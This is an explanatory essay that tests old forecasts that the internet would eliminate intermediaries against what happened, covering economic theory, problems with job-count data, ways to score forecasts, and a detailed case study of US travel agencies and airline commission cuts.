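# How well past forecasts that brokers and agents would disappear held up

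## What intermediaries do and why the internet seemed to make them unnecessary

An intermediary is a person or firm that earns a fee, commission or margin for arranging or easing a deal between a buyer and a seller. Examples include travel agents, real estate agents, stockbrokers, insurance agents, wholesalers and car dealers. From the late 1980s to the 2000s, many writers predicted that computer networks would put intermediaries out of work because buyers could use the networks to find sellers on their own. People now make much the same forecast about artificial intelligence. The older forecasts help in judging how much of it to believe, because enough time has passed to check them against what happened.

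The forecasters expected disintermediation, in which buyers and sellers deal directly and the intermediary loses its place. Bankers used the word first. American Banker's *The End on Intermediaries?* recalled in the 1990s that it used to mean depositors pulling their money out of banks whenever they could get a higher yield elsewhere. Reintermediation is when a new or changed intermediary takes over, as when an online travel agency sells the tickets that a high street shop used to sell. Writers of the period used this second word loosely. McCubbrey's *Disintermediation and Reintermediation in the U.S. Air Travel Distribution Industry* (1999) used it for the arrival of new online firms, while others used it for the comeback of the old ones. Here it covers both, though they have very different effects on the travel agent. If a website replaces the travel agency, the traveller still has an intermediary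 but the agent has lost a job, so a forecast that middlemen will vanish can fail in the same year that a forecast that travel agents will lose their jobs comes true.

### The jobs inside one commission

When an agent sells a house, a single fee can cover seven separate jobs. The first is finding and listing, in which the agent photographs the house, describes it and advertises it where buyers look. The second is matching, which means identifying who among those buyers wants this house and can pay for it. The agent also gives advice, such as whether the asking price is too high or whether the seller should mend the roof first. The fourth job is negotiation, in which the agent carries offers between two parties who may be making the largest deal of their lives. Once they agree, somebody has to handle the forms, deadlines and keys. This is execution, the carrying out of a transaction the client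 has already decided on. The last two jobs are less visible. The agent's name and licence lend some weight to statements about the house, such as that the cellar is dry, and the buyer may be able to sue the agent if those statements turn out to be false.

A computer network makes listing nearly free, helps a good deal with matching, and can carry documents. The web of the 1990s did far less for advice, haggling, vouching and liability. How exposed an occupation is therefore depends on which of these services its customers are paying for. Someone who already knows he wants a hundred shares of a particular company needs little more than execution, while someone selling a dead parent's house may need nearly all of these services.

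Wholesalers and retailers break large lots of goods into small ones, keep an assortment under one roof, hold stock near the customer, check quality and deal with complaints after the sale. Intermediaries also bundle purchases. In *Sarkar, Butler & Steinfield (1995) “Intermediaries and Cybermediaries” Revisited*, Rensmann and Klein (2011) point out that a traveller who books directly has to complete three transactions, for the flight, the room and the car, instead of one through an intermediary.

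### The argument for removal

Robert Benjamin and Rolf Wigand made the economic case most fully for consumer goods. They divided a price into production costs, coordination costs and a profit margin (Benjamin and Wigand (1995), *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway*). Coordination costs are the costs of finding out who sells a product, at what price, in what quantity and by when, and then settling the terms. Intermediaries earn their income largely by handling these tasks. Because information technology kept getting cheaper, Benjamin and Wigand expected the unit cost of coordination to approach zero. If a buyer and a maker can find each other and agree terms for almost nothing, they have little reason to pay an intermediary.

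Benjamin and Wigand use the example of a shirt. The consumer pays $52.72 when it passes from manufacturer to wholesaler to retailer, $41.34 without the wholesaler, and $20.45 when the manufacturer sells directly to the consumer. They put the saving from removing the wholesaler at about 28 percent, but $11.38 is about 22 percent of $52.72 (it is 28 percent of the lower price). Removing both stages saves about 61 percent, which is the figure later writers repeated.

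The calculation removes a stage and its entire cost, but somebody still has to stock the shirt in every size and take back the ones that do not fit. If the manufacturer does this, part of the $32.27 saving goes back into the price. Benjamin and Wigand allowed for parcel carriers to deliver the shirt, and they expected the manufacturer to try to keep some of the saving. They had no estimate of what the retailer's other work would cost once the retailer was gone.

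This idea rested on an older and more general theory from Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986), in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, an outline of an article published in full in 1987. They compared two ways of organising supply. In a market, a buyer chooses among many sellers. In a hierarchy, as they used the term, managers decide, and the buyer has one supplier, which may be a department of the same firm or a tied company outside it. Markets have lower production costs because many buyers share the same producers, but higher coordination costs because buyers must gather information and guard against being cheated. Cheap computing lowers coordination costs everywhere, but it helps markets more because those costs were their disadvantage. Malone and colleagues therefore predicted a general shift towards markets.

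They limited their forecast, expecting electronic hierarchies to remain useful for products that are made to suit one buyer or are hard to describe, because coordination in a market costs most for those products. A house, or the right life insurance for a family with an unusual income, is harder to describe than an airline seat. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect all brokers to disappear at the same pace.

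A shift to markets is not necessarily a shift away from brokers. The 1987 article links the two through a further claim, the "electronic brokerage effect", which holds that an electronic market can do much of what a broker does in connecting buyers with sellers. As Rensmann and Klein summarise it, brokers would then become dispensable. But in the best example that Malone and colleagues had in 1986, intermediaries gained business. Computerised reservation systems had been put in the hands of travel agents, which made the agents more useful and doubled their share of airline bookings from 35 to 70 percent, at the expense of direct bookings with the airlines' sales departments.

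Benjamin and Wigand were also more careful than their later reputation suggests. They wrote that all intermediaries between manufacturer and consumer "may be threatened", most likely over a ten-year period, and said the change depended on high-capacity connections to every home. They acknowledged that electronic markets had spread less than the theory implied. Large companies had been using their new links to tie themselves to fewer suppliers. Xerox, for example, had gone from several thousand suppliers to several hundred.

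They also saw that someone would have to run the electronic market and might profit greatly from it. Their example was OneSource, through which the stockbroking firm Charles Schwab sold other companies' mutual funds. A typical fund charged its investors 0.5 percent a year and gave Schwab half of that, so Schwab received about $25 million a year from the funds on $10 billion of assets. Schwab was an intermediary gaining ground, although others cite the article for the claim that intermediaries would disappear.

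### The argument that networks breed middlemen

Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield replied the same year, in *Intermediaries and Cybermediaries* (1995), that networks would probably strengthen many traditional intermediaries and create new ones, which they named cybermediaries. They disputed the assumptions that transaction costs would fall to zero and that a transaction is indivisible. If some costs remain, it matters who can do the work most cheaply, and if a transaction has several parts, different firms can handle them.

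They set the reasoning out more formally in *Cybermediaries in Electronic Marketspace* (1998). A producer who sells directly bears the cost of doing the selling work, S, and of managing its own people who do it, C. A producer who uses an intermediary bears the corresponding costs S′ and C′. The intermediary gets the business when

S′ + C′ < S + C.

S′ is usually below S, because a specialist spreads its costs over many producers, while C′ is usually above C, because outsiders are harder to manage than staff. Suppose selling directly costs 10 + 2 = 12 and selling through an intermediary costs 6 + 5 = 11, so the producer uses the intermediary. If a network then makes it easier to reach customers and S drops from 10 to 7, direct selling costs 9, and the producer stops using the intermediary. The removal argument is based only on this drop in S. But the same network also makes the intermediary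 easier to deal with. If C′ falls from 5 to 2, selling through the intermediary costs 8, and the producer uses it again.

This objection defeats the claim that cheap communication must remove intermediaries, but it does not establish that they will stay. Comparing costs before and after the network gives four possible results: direct selling persists, direct selling displaces an intermediary, a new intermediary displaces direct selling, or an old intermediary remains. The model would have given a forecaster in 1995 better reasons to doubt that intermediaries would disappear, but, as Rensmann and Klein complain, it cannot predict which result will occur in which circumstances, or how large the shift will be.

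Sarkar and colleagues predicted that the intermediary's services would be split among separate firms, with one locating products, another reviewing them and a third handling payment, so that more organisations would be involved in a sale. They also noted that intermediaries can retaliate, a risk that comparing costs alone leaves out. Air France once considered giving large corporate customers their own ticket printers, which would have let them bypass travel agencies, but dropped the plan for fear of retaliation. Few travellers were reserving seats over Minitel, the French network that preceded the web, and the airline could not risk angering the agents who brought in most of its other bookings.

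People in business were having the same argument. Scott Cook, chairman of the software company Intuit, told a conference of bank marketers that intermediaries would flourish, because they exist only where they add more value than they cost, and on the internet their costs were tiny. Intuit hoped to be one of those intermediaries. *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries* (Bailey and Bakos, 1997) offered firmer evidence. It examined thirteen firms engaged in electronic commerce and found new roles for intermediaries, such as gathering many sellers in one place and matching them with customers. Because it covered only firms already in electronic commerce, it could not measure how many older roles were being lost.

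Chircu and Kauffman (1999), in *Strategies for Internet Middlemen in the Intermediation/Disintermediation/Reintermediation Cycle*, present the two sides as stages in a cycle. An online-only firm enters a market with one traditional intermediary and offers the same matching service at lower cost, at first to few customers. As it wins business, the traditional firm's ties to buyers and sellers weaken. The traditional firm then copies the technology, uses it with its existing customers and suppliers, and recovers its position. The newcomer becomes a smaller rival or supplies software to the incumbents. The cycle can begin again when another technology arrives.

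The last stage of the cycle, in which the old intermediaries regain their place, is the doubtful one. Chircu and Kauffman thought it very likely that a powerful incumbent could imitate the entrant, and one of their examples was Barnes and Noble's online response to Amazon. But in books and music the entrants won. INSEAD Knowledge's *What happened to disintermediation?* found that Amazon and Apple's iTunes had become the most powerful companies in those trades, and attributed this to scale, one-stop shopping and a brand that customers trusted. Authors and bands were expected to sell directly to the public, but most did not. Intermediation survived in those trades, though many of the old intermediaries did not recover.

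Opinion among researchers changed quickly. By 1999, Jin and Robey's *Explaining Cybermediation* called the early forecasts that intermediaries would disappear shortsighted. That judgment was a little hasty, because six of the ten years in Benjamin and Wigand's forecast remained. Wigand later co-wrote *The social embeddedness of transactions* (Sawyer, Crowston and colleagues, 2003), a study of American house sales that describes its subject as the disintermediation "or, more accurately, the reintermediation" of real estate agents.

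### Counting brokers

To tell whether an occupation shrank, we need a count of the people working in it, which this theory can't provide. The American sources for that headcount disagree, sometimes greatly. Three of them come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts jobs by occupation and publishes ten-year projections.

| Source | Who is in it | What to watch for |
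|---|---|---|
| BLS employer survey (Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics) | Full- and part-time jobs on employers' payrolls, including paid owners of incorporated firms | Leaves out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms |
| Household survey (Current Population Survey) | People who report working in the occupation, whether employed or self-employed | Rests on a sample of households, so figures for small occupations jump about |
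| BLS projections table (National Employment Matrix) | Payroll jobs, plus self-employed workers taken from the household survey | Mixes sources and counts jobs, so one person can appear twice |
| Trade membership and licence counts | Everyone who pays dues or holds a licence | Includes people who have not made a sale in years |

The choice of data source hardly matters for most occupations. In August 2012 the household survey found 8.9 million unincorporated self-employed workers among 140.3 million people working outside agriculture, or about 6 percent, according to *Employed persons in nonagricultural industries by sex and class of worker* (2012). The choice matters more for commission work, because many real estate and insurance agents are independent contractors who work under a firm's name. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tells employers to leave out contractors who are not on the payroll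 and workers whom unemployment insurance does not cover. Suppose a town has 100 agents, of whom 20 draw a salary, and another 60 people who hold a licence but don't use it. The employer survey should count 20 agents, a perfect household survey 100, and the licensing board 160.

The same occupation can look small or very large depending on the source, so a careless comparison can show a collapse or a boom that never happened. Comparing a licence count from 1995 with an employer-survey figure from 2025 would make almost any commission trade appear to have shrunk drastically. Even figures from a single source can mislead over time. An agent who incorporates a one-person business and draws a salary from it enters the employer survey while doing the same work, and a brokerage that puts its contractors on the payroll adds jobs to the count without adding agents.

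## Finding the old forecasts and stating them so they can be checked

Searching for old predictions about the internet soon turns up lists that people compiled because the predictions had failed. Anyone who scores such a list will conclude that forecasters were usually wrong, however accurate forecasts were overall. It is safer to choose sources before knowing how their forecasts turned out, and then to collect every forecast in them about brokers and agents, including the dull ones and those that came true.

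The best source for the early 1990s is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at the university, compiled it in 2003 with the help of 65 undergraduates. According to the university, the team spent a month listing 200 prominent internet figures, then eight months searching for those names in books, newspapers, magazines and search engines. They also included predictions they came across by other people, and drew on nearly 500 publications in all. They did not mark the predictions right or wrong, because it was too early to judge most of them. This makes the collection more useful, since the compilers could not have chosen forecasts based on how they would look twenty years later.

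The database stops at 1995, so it has nothing from the dot-com boom. The search began with famous people, and Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte are over-represented because each had written a book of predictions. The compilers call it "only a sample" and warn that reporters may have altered what people said. One forecast about middlemen is filed under shopping and others under employment, e-commerce or a general heading, so a search of any single subtopic would miss most of them.

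### What the forecasters wrote

Larry Press, a professor of computer information systems at California State University, Dominguez Hills, wrote about online shopping in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 1994, in a passage reproduced by Elon University. Online shopping was still "a drop in the bucket", but Press cited an estimate by the research firm Forrester that it would reach $4.8 billion by 1998. If it became substantial, he wrote, the country would not need many of its warehouses and shops, though people might still go to a mall for fresh vegetables, lunch or boutique clothing. Video, music, software and news might reach buyers without a shop. "Market-making businesses", including real estate listings, travel agencies and the brokerage of securities and commodities, "may disappear". He thought the change in employment over the coming century might compare with the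 twentieth century's move out of farming.

Steven Levy and two co-authors made a vaguer forecast in *Newsweek* in December 1995. In the passage that Elon University logged, they wrote that "whole industries might go away", particularly in distribution, once businesses could send the same materials straight to customers over the net. They named no occupation and admitted that no one really knew what connecting hundreds of millions of people would mean.

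In *The Road Ahead* (1995), Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, wrote that middlemen would have to add real value to justify a commission, and that those who did would "thrive". He has a reputation for having written off the middleman in the book, and he did imagine the network as "the ultimate go-between, the universal middleman". In the extracts that Elon University collected, a shopper tells a computer to find the best price, or to haggle with the sellers' computers. In a passage that Elon University took from page 181, Gates wrote that stockbrokers would "probably have to offer something beyond just purchasing securities", while the volume of trading would soar. In the terms used here, he expected execution to lose its value and advice to keep it. He also wrote, on page 254 according to Elon University, that it would take "many years" before there were "significantly fewer middlemen".

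Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, was more interested in publishers than brokers. In *Being Digital* (1995) he argued that once a writer is established, a distributor adds "less and less". His example, in the entry Elon University logged, was the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff. If one internet user in 200 paid two cents for each of 100 stories a year, Markoff would earn $1 million. That sum requires 100 million people online, an optimistic figure for 1995. Negroponte also conceded that he would never have heard of Markoff without the newspaper, so the newspaper had already acted as an intermediary.

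Don Tapscott, a Canadian business writer, used stronger language. In material that an insurance trade body published around its 1997 conference, reprinted as CompleteMarkets' *The Digital Economy*, he wrote that digital networks were eliminating "middleman functions", which in insurance meant "eliminating the agent". Soon afterwards he wrote that a broker with good information and people skills could "move up the value chain" instead. His one dated forecast was that insurance companies that failed to reinvent themselves around digital media would be "gone in a decade", and he said he was "convinced" of it. This is hard to test, because he could say that any company still trading in 2007 had reinvented itself.

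By March 2000 some writers had dropped the qualifications. Pinto (2000), in *Disintermediation Stirs up Industrial Automation*, told readers of an industrial controls newsletter that businesses such as real estate agents, stockbrokers and travel agents "are disappearing rapidly". Press had named nearly the same trades but had qualified the forecast with "may".

Stephen Dubner and Steven Levitt, who wrote *Freakonomics*, published a *New York Times Magazine* column about real estate agents in March 2006, called "Endangered Species" and also circulated as *The Boston-Minneapolis Hypothesis*. They priced a listing agent's work at 40 hours at $100 an hour, plus $750 to list the house. That came to $4,750, compared with a 6 percent commission of $30,000 on a $500,000 house. Travel agents and stockbrokers had "roamed the earth in vast numbers" in 1999, they wrote, and real estate agents were "about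 to join the endangered-species list". Yet they expected "a handful" of full-fee agents to thrive, and discount, flat-fee and hourly brokers to take much of the remaining business. Those brokers are also real estate agents, so the forecast about full-fee agents could prove right with little change in the total number of agents.

### The people who disagreed

Plenty of people disagreed at the time. The Economist's *Facts and friction* (March 1996), published a few months after Gates's book, argued that the internet was more likely to help middlemen than to eliminate them. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley, supplied the main argument. Travel agents who prospered because they could use the airlines' booking systems would lose that advantage, but anyone could then become a travel agent without learning those systems, so there might be many more agents. The magazine added that higher productivity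 would raise wages, and that people whose time is worth more pay others to do more for them. It accepted that some middlemen would go out of business.

American Banker reported that opinion on the web had "turned 180 degrees". It quoted Scott Cook, who called the conventional wisdom "bogus", and Paul Callahan of Forrester, who expected a new kind of firm, the "Internet transaction broker", to charge fees for bringing buyers and sellers together. A few years earlier, Press had used Forrester's sales figure to support a forecast of fewer brokers. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo told the interviewer Paul Schindler that disintermediation was "just dead wrong" and that there would be "more middlemen than ever". By September 1997, *Using the Web to help, hinder your resellers* (Tweney, 1997) already described the talk of eliminating the middleman in the past tense.

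Michael Hammer, a management writer, made the case from the customer's side in "The Myth of Disintermediation" (*InformationWeek*, July 2000), which CustomerThink quotes at length. Someone buying an air-conditioning system needs help working out how much cooling the building requires, which system to choose and what ductwork it needs, and then needs somebody to install it. The manufacturer has no local staff to do this. Hammer concluded that the distribution channel was "here to stay, but not in its current form".

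The dissenters' forecasts are no easier to check than the ones they criticized. Hammer's conclusion fits almost any outcome except the complete disappearance of brokers and agents, and Saffo gave no date. Varian came closest to a testable claim because he named an occupation and a reason it might grow, though he too said "maybe".

### Turning a sentence into a record

Before the big database, a smaller Elon study, Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet*, collected 244 statements made between 1993 and 1995, mostly from the *New York Times*, *Wired* and other large publications. It did not grade the statements, because most were worded in ways that made them "impossible to measure". Few had real dates, and phrases such as "in the years ahead" were common. Book and Frontani instead sorted the statements into types, using a scheme from the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool's study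 of predictions about the telephone. Statements of one type predicted how people would use the internet. Those of another also predicted how society would change as a result. Different coders agreed between 89 and 100 percent of the time.

"Travellers will book flights online" is a forecast about use, and "so travel agencies will close" adds a consequence. Separating the two helps because a forecaster can be right about the booking and wrong about the agencies. Scoring forecasts about jobs requires more detail, but seven fields are enough. The table fills in those fields for what Press wrote about travel agencies.

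| Field | What to record | Press (1994) |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Each trade named, with a separate record for each | Travel agencies |
| Measure | Jobs, firms, commissions or market share | Businesses |
| Direction | Growth, decline or a change in the work | Decline |
| Size | How large the change will be | Total: "disappear" |
| Date | When it will have happened | None, apart from a later mention of the "coming century" |
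| Condition | What must happen first | Online shopping "becomes substantial" |
| Confidence | A probability, or the forecaster's own word | "May" |

Only the top half of the table is fairly firm. Press never defined "substantial", and although the $4.8 billion might serve as a threshold, he did not use it as one. Because he gave no date, a critic in 2010 could only say that the agencies had not disappeared yet. The word "may" is a worse problem, and adding a date would not solve it. Someone who thinks an event has a 5 percent chance of happening can say that it may happen, and so can someone who puts the chance at 60 percent. If every travel agency closed, Press could claim to have foreseen it, and if the number of agencies doubled, he could point out that he had only said "may".

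Checking the other trades Press named requires separate records for each, and his real-estate forecast is easy to misread. He wrote "real-estate listings", and listing is only one of the seven jobs that an agent's fee covers. Listings could move entirely to free websites while the same agents kept doing the other six jobs.

Forecasts of lower commission rates also need to be checked separately from forecasts of fewer agents, because rates can fall while the number of agents rises. In a study that Dubner and Levitt describe, the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti compared house sales in 282 American metropolitan areas. In 1990 a typical house in Boston cost about twice as much as one in Minneapolis, and commission rates were the same, so each sale in Boston paid about twice as much. The extra money drew in more agents until the typical Boston agent sold 3.3 houses a year, against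 6.6 in Minneapolis, and earned no more. In a trade this easy to enter, the number of agents follows the total commission on offer. Suppose the web cuts the commission rate from 6 percent to 4.5 percent while house prices double and the number of sales stays the same. Total commission would rise by half, and the number of agents could well rise with it.

The other forecasts have gaps in different places.

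| Forecaster | What changes | Date | Condition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and co-authors (1995) | Whole industries go, especially in distribution | None | Businesses can send materials direct to customers | "Might" |
| Gates (1995) | "Significantly fewer" middlemen | After "many years" | People use the network widely for shopping | "Will" |
| Varian (1996) | More intermediaries, with travel agents as the example | None | The internet keeps spreading | "Maybe" |
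| Tapscott (1997) | Insurance companies go | A decade | They fail to reinvent themselves | "Convinced" |
| Hammer (2000) | Distributors change but stay | None | None | Flat statement |
| Pinto (2000) | Real estate agents, stockbrokers and travel agents disappear | Already under way | None | Flat statement |
| Dubner and Levitt (2006) | Most full-fee real estate agents lose their place | "About to" | Property websites become more popular | "Surely" |

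A strict reading takes each forecast exactly as worded. "Disappear" then means that almost nobody is left, and a forecast can't be scored if it has no date or is worded no more firmly than "may", "might" or "maybe". This rules out Press, Levy, Varian and Hammer, along with Gates's forecast about the number of middlemen. Pinto can still be scored because he described something that was supposedly happening in March 2000. Tapscott can be scored only if someone can say what counts as reinvention.

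A lenient reader takes each forecast to mean that headcount in the named occupation will fall by at least a third within twenty years of publication. If the forecaster gave a date or chose another measure, such as commissions, the reader uses that instead. On this reading, Press predicted that by 2014 there would be at least a third fewer travel agents, stockbrokers and real estate agents than in 1994. The one-third threshold is arbitrary. It is generous to someone who wrote "disappear", since two-thirds of the workers could remain, but small survey errors would not produce a fall that large. The lenient reading is hard on Press in treating his "may" as a prediction. Later sections still use it for their verdicts because the strict reading leaves too little to score. Very few forecasters made this interpretation unnecessary by publishing probabilities, as Carl Frey and Michael Osborne did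 for several hundred occupations in 2013.

### Famous failures and altered quotations

Suppose forecasters made twenty predictions and ten came true. If people still repeat eight of the failures but only two of the successes, the forecasters will seem to have been right a fifth of the time instead of half. Selective repetition distorts the record of sceptics too. The astronomer Clifford Stoll called the idea that business would move from malls to networks "baloney", and writers were still bringing it up long afterwards, as in PYMNTS's *Retail Reinvention*. A collection built around Stoll would suggest that doubting the internet was always foolish, while one built around Pinto would suggest the opposite.

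Selection begins even earlier, when forecasters choose which jobs to write about. In *The Social Life of Information*, Brown and Duguid noticed that predictions of disintermediation always seemed to feature unpopular trades, such as travel agents, car salespeople, bankers and real estate agents. They called this "wishful endism". Dubner and Levitt's column fits the description: it opens by saying that hardly any occupation attracts less goodwill than the real estate agent. Brown and Duguid also followed the meter reader, whose job writers had declared doomed in *Fortune* in 1952, *National Geographic* in 1970 and a book by Jeremy Rifkin in 1995. Because these three forecasts concern the same job, they are not independent, and anyone who calculates a success rate has to decide how to count them.

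Forecasts also change as people repeat them. Gates had written that it would take many years before there were significantly fewer middlemen. Within months *The Economist* said that in his vision consumers could buy whatever they wanted "with no need of middlemen". That fairly summarizes the book's passage about the universal middleman, but not its other remarks. Ten years later Thomas Stevens, president of the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, wrote in a reply to Dubner and Levitt that Gates had predicted the internet would cut the number of real estate agents in half. The blog post *Everybody seems to be a real estate expert* (2006) reprints his letter. Gates gives no such figure in any of the passages quoted above, so nobody should score him on that prediction until someone finds where he made it.

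Stevens's own side did the same to Dubner and Levitt. REALTOR Magazine's *Stevens* (2006) described the pair's column as predicting that full-service agents were "headed for extinction", and left out the handful they expected to thrive. Another writer, in *The Disintermediation That Wasn't* (2006), recalled that real estate had been "predicted to be toast". He cited a 1997 article by John Baen and Randall Guttery, but by his own summary they had predicted fewer jobs, lower commissions and more sellers dealing directly.

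Retelling can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was. Twenty years after *The Digital Economy*, Don Tapscott's own website described the book as having detailed "the disappearance of the 'agent' class", with the travel site Expedia as the perfect example. That summary leaves out the brokers who were expected to move up the value chain. Vague wording has a similar effect. Peter Rinearson, who wrote *The Road Ahead* with Gates, said in GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* that Gates's vision had proved "remarkably accurate, painted broadly". By contrast, Negroponte once guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, and Book and Frontani note that he drew a good deal of criticism for giving a number.

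## What happened to travel agents

Travel agents are the occupation for which the forecasts of decline largely came true. Travel agencies in the United States had about 185,000 jobs in 2000 and half as many ten years later. Donald McCubbrey of the University of Denver collected forecasts for the trade with numbers and dates, which Press, Gates and Pinto never supplied. In 1997 and 1998 he asked a panel of experts how many agencies would be left in 2002 and 2007, and in 2005 he published a check on their answers.

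### The panel's forecast

McCubbrey used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed because experts meeting in person tended to defer to the most respected or loudest person. In a Delphi study, the experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, and the organiser averages the answers and sends out further rounds until opinions settle. McCubbrey found his experts through a well-connected agency owner in Denver, then asked those who joined to nominate others. Twenty-five people agreed to take part, and eight dropped out. The 17 who finished were nine consultants, four people from travel agencies, three from trade associations and one from an internet agency. No airline employee stayed to the end, although the airlines decided how much agents earned on each ticket.

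After three rounds, ending in June 1998, the panel expected the number of agency firms to fall from 22,806 in 1997 to 17,030 in 2002 (down 25 percent) and 13,283 in 2007 (down 42 percent from 1997). It expected traditional agencies to handle 58.9 percent of air travel sales in 2002 and 46.7 percent in 2007.

McCubbrey wrote the follow-up with Richard Taylor. Their count of agencies came from the Airlines Reporting Corporation (ARC), which settles payments between agencies and airlines. ARC listed 16,513 agency firms at the end of 2002, about 3 percent fewer than the panel had forecast. The panel's forecast for electronic tickets also held up. It expected between 51 and 87 percent of travellers to use them by 2002, depending on the type of customer, and by March 2003 electronic tickets made up more than 80 percent of all tickets.

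The total was much more accurate than its parts.

| Agency's yearly air sales | Firms in 1997 | Forecast for 2002 | Actual in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | 13,048 | 7,833 | 12,142 |
| $1–2 million | 5,583 | 4,267 | 2,109 |
| $2–5 million | 3,065 | 3,510 | 1,319 |
| Over $5 million | 1,110 | 1,420 | 943 |
| All | 22,806 | 17,030 | 16,513 |

The panel expected two in five of the smallest agencies to disappear and the larger ones to multiply. But the smallest group shrank by only 7 percent, while the number of agencies selling between $1 million and $5 million fell by 60 percent. The forecast had 4,309 too few agencies in the smallest group and 4,826 too many in the others, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the total. Some of this may come from the table sorting agencies by air sales, which dropped sharply after 2000. A firm whose air sales slipped from $1.2 million to $900,000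 moved into the smallest group without closing. Even so, an agency owner who had used the forecast to decide whether to grow or stay small would have been badly misled.

The panel also underestimated how fast customers would leave traditional agencies. It expected these agencies to book 58.9 percent of North American air travel in 2002, but they booked 47 percent, about the share the panel had expected for 2007.

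The nearest available count for 2007 is of agency locations, and one firm may have several. ARC's sales report for January 2008 covered 18,203 retail locations, according to the trade site Travel Agent Central. Travel Weekly's *ARC Figures Show Sales Up, Agencies Down* gives a comparable figure of 30,397 for ten years earlier. That is a fall of 40 percent, close to the 42 percent the panel had predicted for firms. The comparison is rough, because the 2008 figure may include kinds of office that the earlier one leaves out, and because firms and locations can decline at different rates. Firms with branches became much rarer. ARC listed 2,178 head offices at the end of 1997, and Business Travel News' *2008 Business Travel Survey* (2008) gives 898 for 2007. The second forecast was probably about right, but confirming it would require a count of firms.

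### How agents lost the airlines' commission

Before 1995, an American travel agent kept 10 percent of the price of a domestic air ticket. The airline paid this, so the customer saw no charge. *The Travel Agency System Today* (2002) lists the steps the airlines took to end this arrangement. It is a chapter in the final report of a commission that Congress had asked to examine the agents' finances. The last column below shows an agent's calculated earnings on a $600 domestic round trip.

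| Date | Change | Agent's commission |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10 percent, with no limit | $60 |
| February 1995 | Limit of $50 | $50 |
| September 1997 | Rate cut to 8 percent | $48 |
| November 1998 | Limit of $100 on international tickets | $48 |
| October 1999 | Rate cut to 5 percent | $30 |
| August 2001 | Limit cut to $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | Basic domestic commission ended | $0 |

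McCubbrey says airlines cut commissions to 8 percent in September 1998, but Travel Weekly's report on 1997 already attributed agency closures to that cut, so it must have happened by 1997.

Airlines first cut agents' commissions in 1995, a year before they began taking bookings on their own websites. Even in 2000, online sales were only 7 percent of all travel sales, according to *E-Commerce's Impact on the Travel Agency Industry* (Hill and Hill, 2001), a study for the US Small Business Administration. By then, agents' total commissions had already fallen from a peak of $6.64 billion in 1997 to $4.8 billion, although they were selling more air travel than ever. Suppliers' pay cuts hurt the agents first, whereas most forecasters had imagined customers leaving for something cheaper.

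Air France had once dropped a plan to bypass agents because it feared they would retaliate, but U.S. airlines found they had little to fear. Delta, the first to announce the $50 limit on commissions, lost no agency business. TWA dropped the limit for a few months after settling an antitrust case, but won no extra sales and restored it. *The Travel Agency System Today* concludes that the agents' weak response encouraged the airlines to keep cutting commissions. The airlines continued to pay bonuses to agencies with high sales, but small agencies seldom received them.

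Electronic tickets, introduced in 1995, took away another part of the agent's work. Local agents had always been good at writing out paper tickets and getting them to travellers. Without electronic tickets, a website would have had to send its tickets by post or hand them over at the airport. Electronic tickets made up 15 percent of agencies' sales in 1997 and 60 percent of all airline tickets by 2000. Meanwhile, the airlines offered some low fares only on the web and gave frequent flyers extra miles for booking there. Agents complained to the congressional commission that customers were finding fares hundreds of dollars below those the agents could quote.

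As commissions shrank, agents began charging their customers. Fewer than 3 percent of agencies charged service fees for air tickets before 1995, and the industry expected 95 percent to do so by 2002. The usual fee was $20 to $35 a ticket. A traveller who wanted an ordinary return flight could avoid the fee by booking directly with the airline, or pay about $5 at an online agency such as Expedia.

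Many of the travellers who left their agents still used an intermediary. McCubbrey and Taylor cite a survey of people who booked travel online in 2002, in which 61 percent had used an online agency and 57 percent an airline's own site (some had used both). Five airlines launched their own online agency, Orbitz, in June 2001, partly to stop Expedia and Travelocity from becoming as powerful as the old agents had been.

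The agents who remained changed what they sold. Air tickets fell from 56.1 percent of agencies' business in 2000 to 24.7 percent in 2006, according to Travel Agent Central's *ASTA Study*, which reports a survey by the American Society of Travel Agents (ASTA), the main trade body. Cruises and tours grew in their place. The Delphi panel had foreseen this division of work, expecting agents to keep giving advice but lose the job of handling bookings. It ranked agents first for complicated trips but behind the airlines' direct sales for simple ones.

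Business travel split in much the same way. Many large companies had travel agency staff working in their offices, and ARC counted 3,837 of these branches in 1999 but 1,941 in 2007, according to Business Travel News' *Onsites Now Half Of Peak Number*. The defence company BAE Systems moved simple domestic trips online and kept 38 agents for the rest. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco was very satisfied with its agents but still went from 15 to six and a manager. Customers still valued agents' advice, but giving it employed far fewer people than issuing tickets had.

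### How much the 2001 shock helped the panel

The panel could not have foreseen the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and it did not forecast that year's recession. Agencies' air sales fell from $83.5 billion in 2000 to $69.9 billion in 2001, and the number of agencies dropped by another 10.6 percent in the first half of 2002. In a calmer economy, more than 16,513 firms would probably have survived the year, and the forecast would have looked too gloomy. The shock may also have hastened the final commission cuts, since the airlines were short of money. The collapse of the dot-com boom in 2000, also unexpected, helped agents by making it harder for online rivals to raise funds.

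The decline had started well before the attacks. In 1997 agencies sold a record $70.5 billion of travel through ARC, yet 1,882 locations voluntarily gave up their accreditation, up from 1,020 in 1994. Jobs also kept falling after the economy recovered, from 144,500 in 2002 to 120,900 in 2007, which suggests that the attacks and the recession were not the main cause. The panel was lucky to come within 3 percent in 2002, but it would have been right about the direction anyway.

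### Counting the jobs

An agency can close without anyone losing a job, for example when it merges with another or its owner starts working from home. The most consistent count of jobs is a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that runs from 1987 to 2025 and is available on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Despite its title, *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services* (2026) covers only travel agencies. It includes self-employed people who have not incorporated.

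| Year | Jobs in US travel agencies |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 169,700 |
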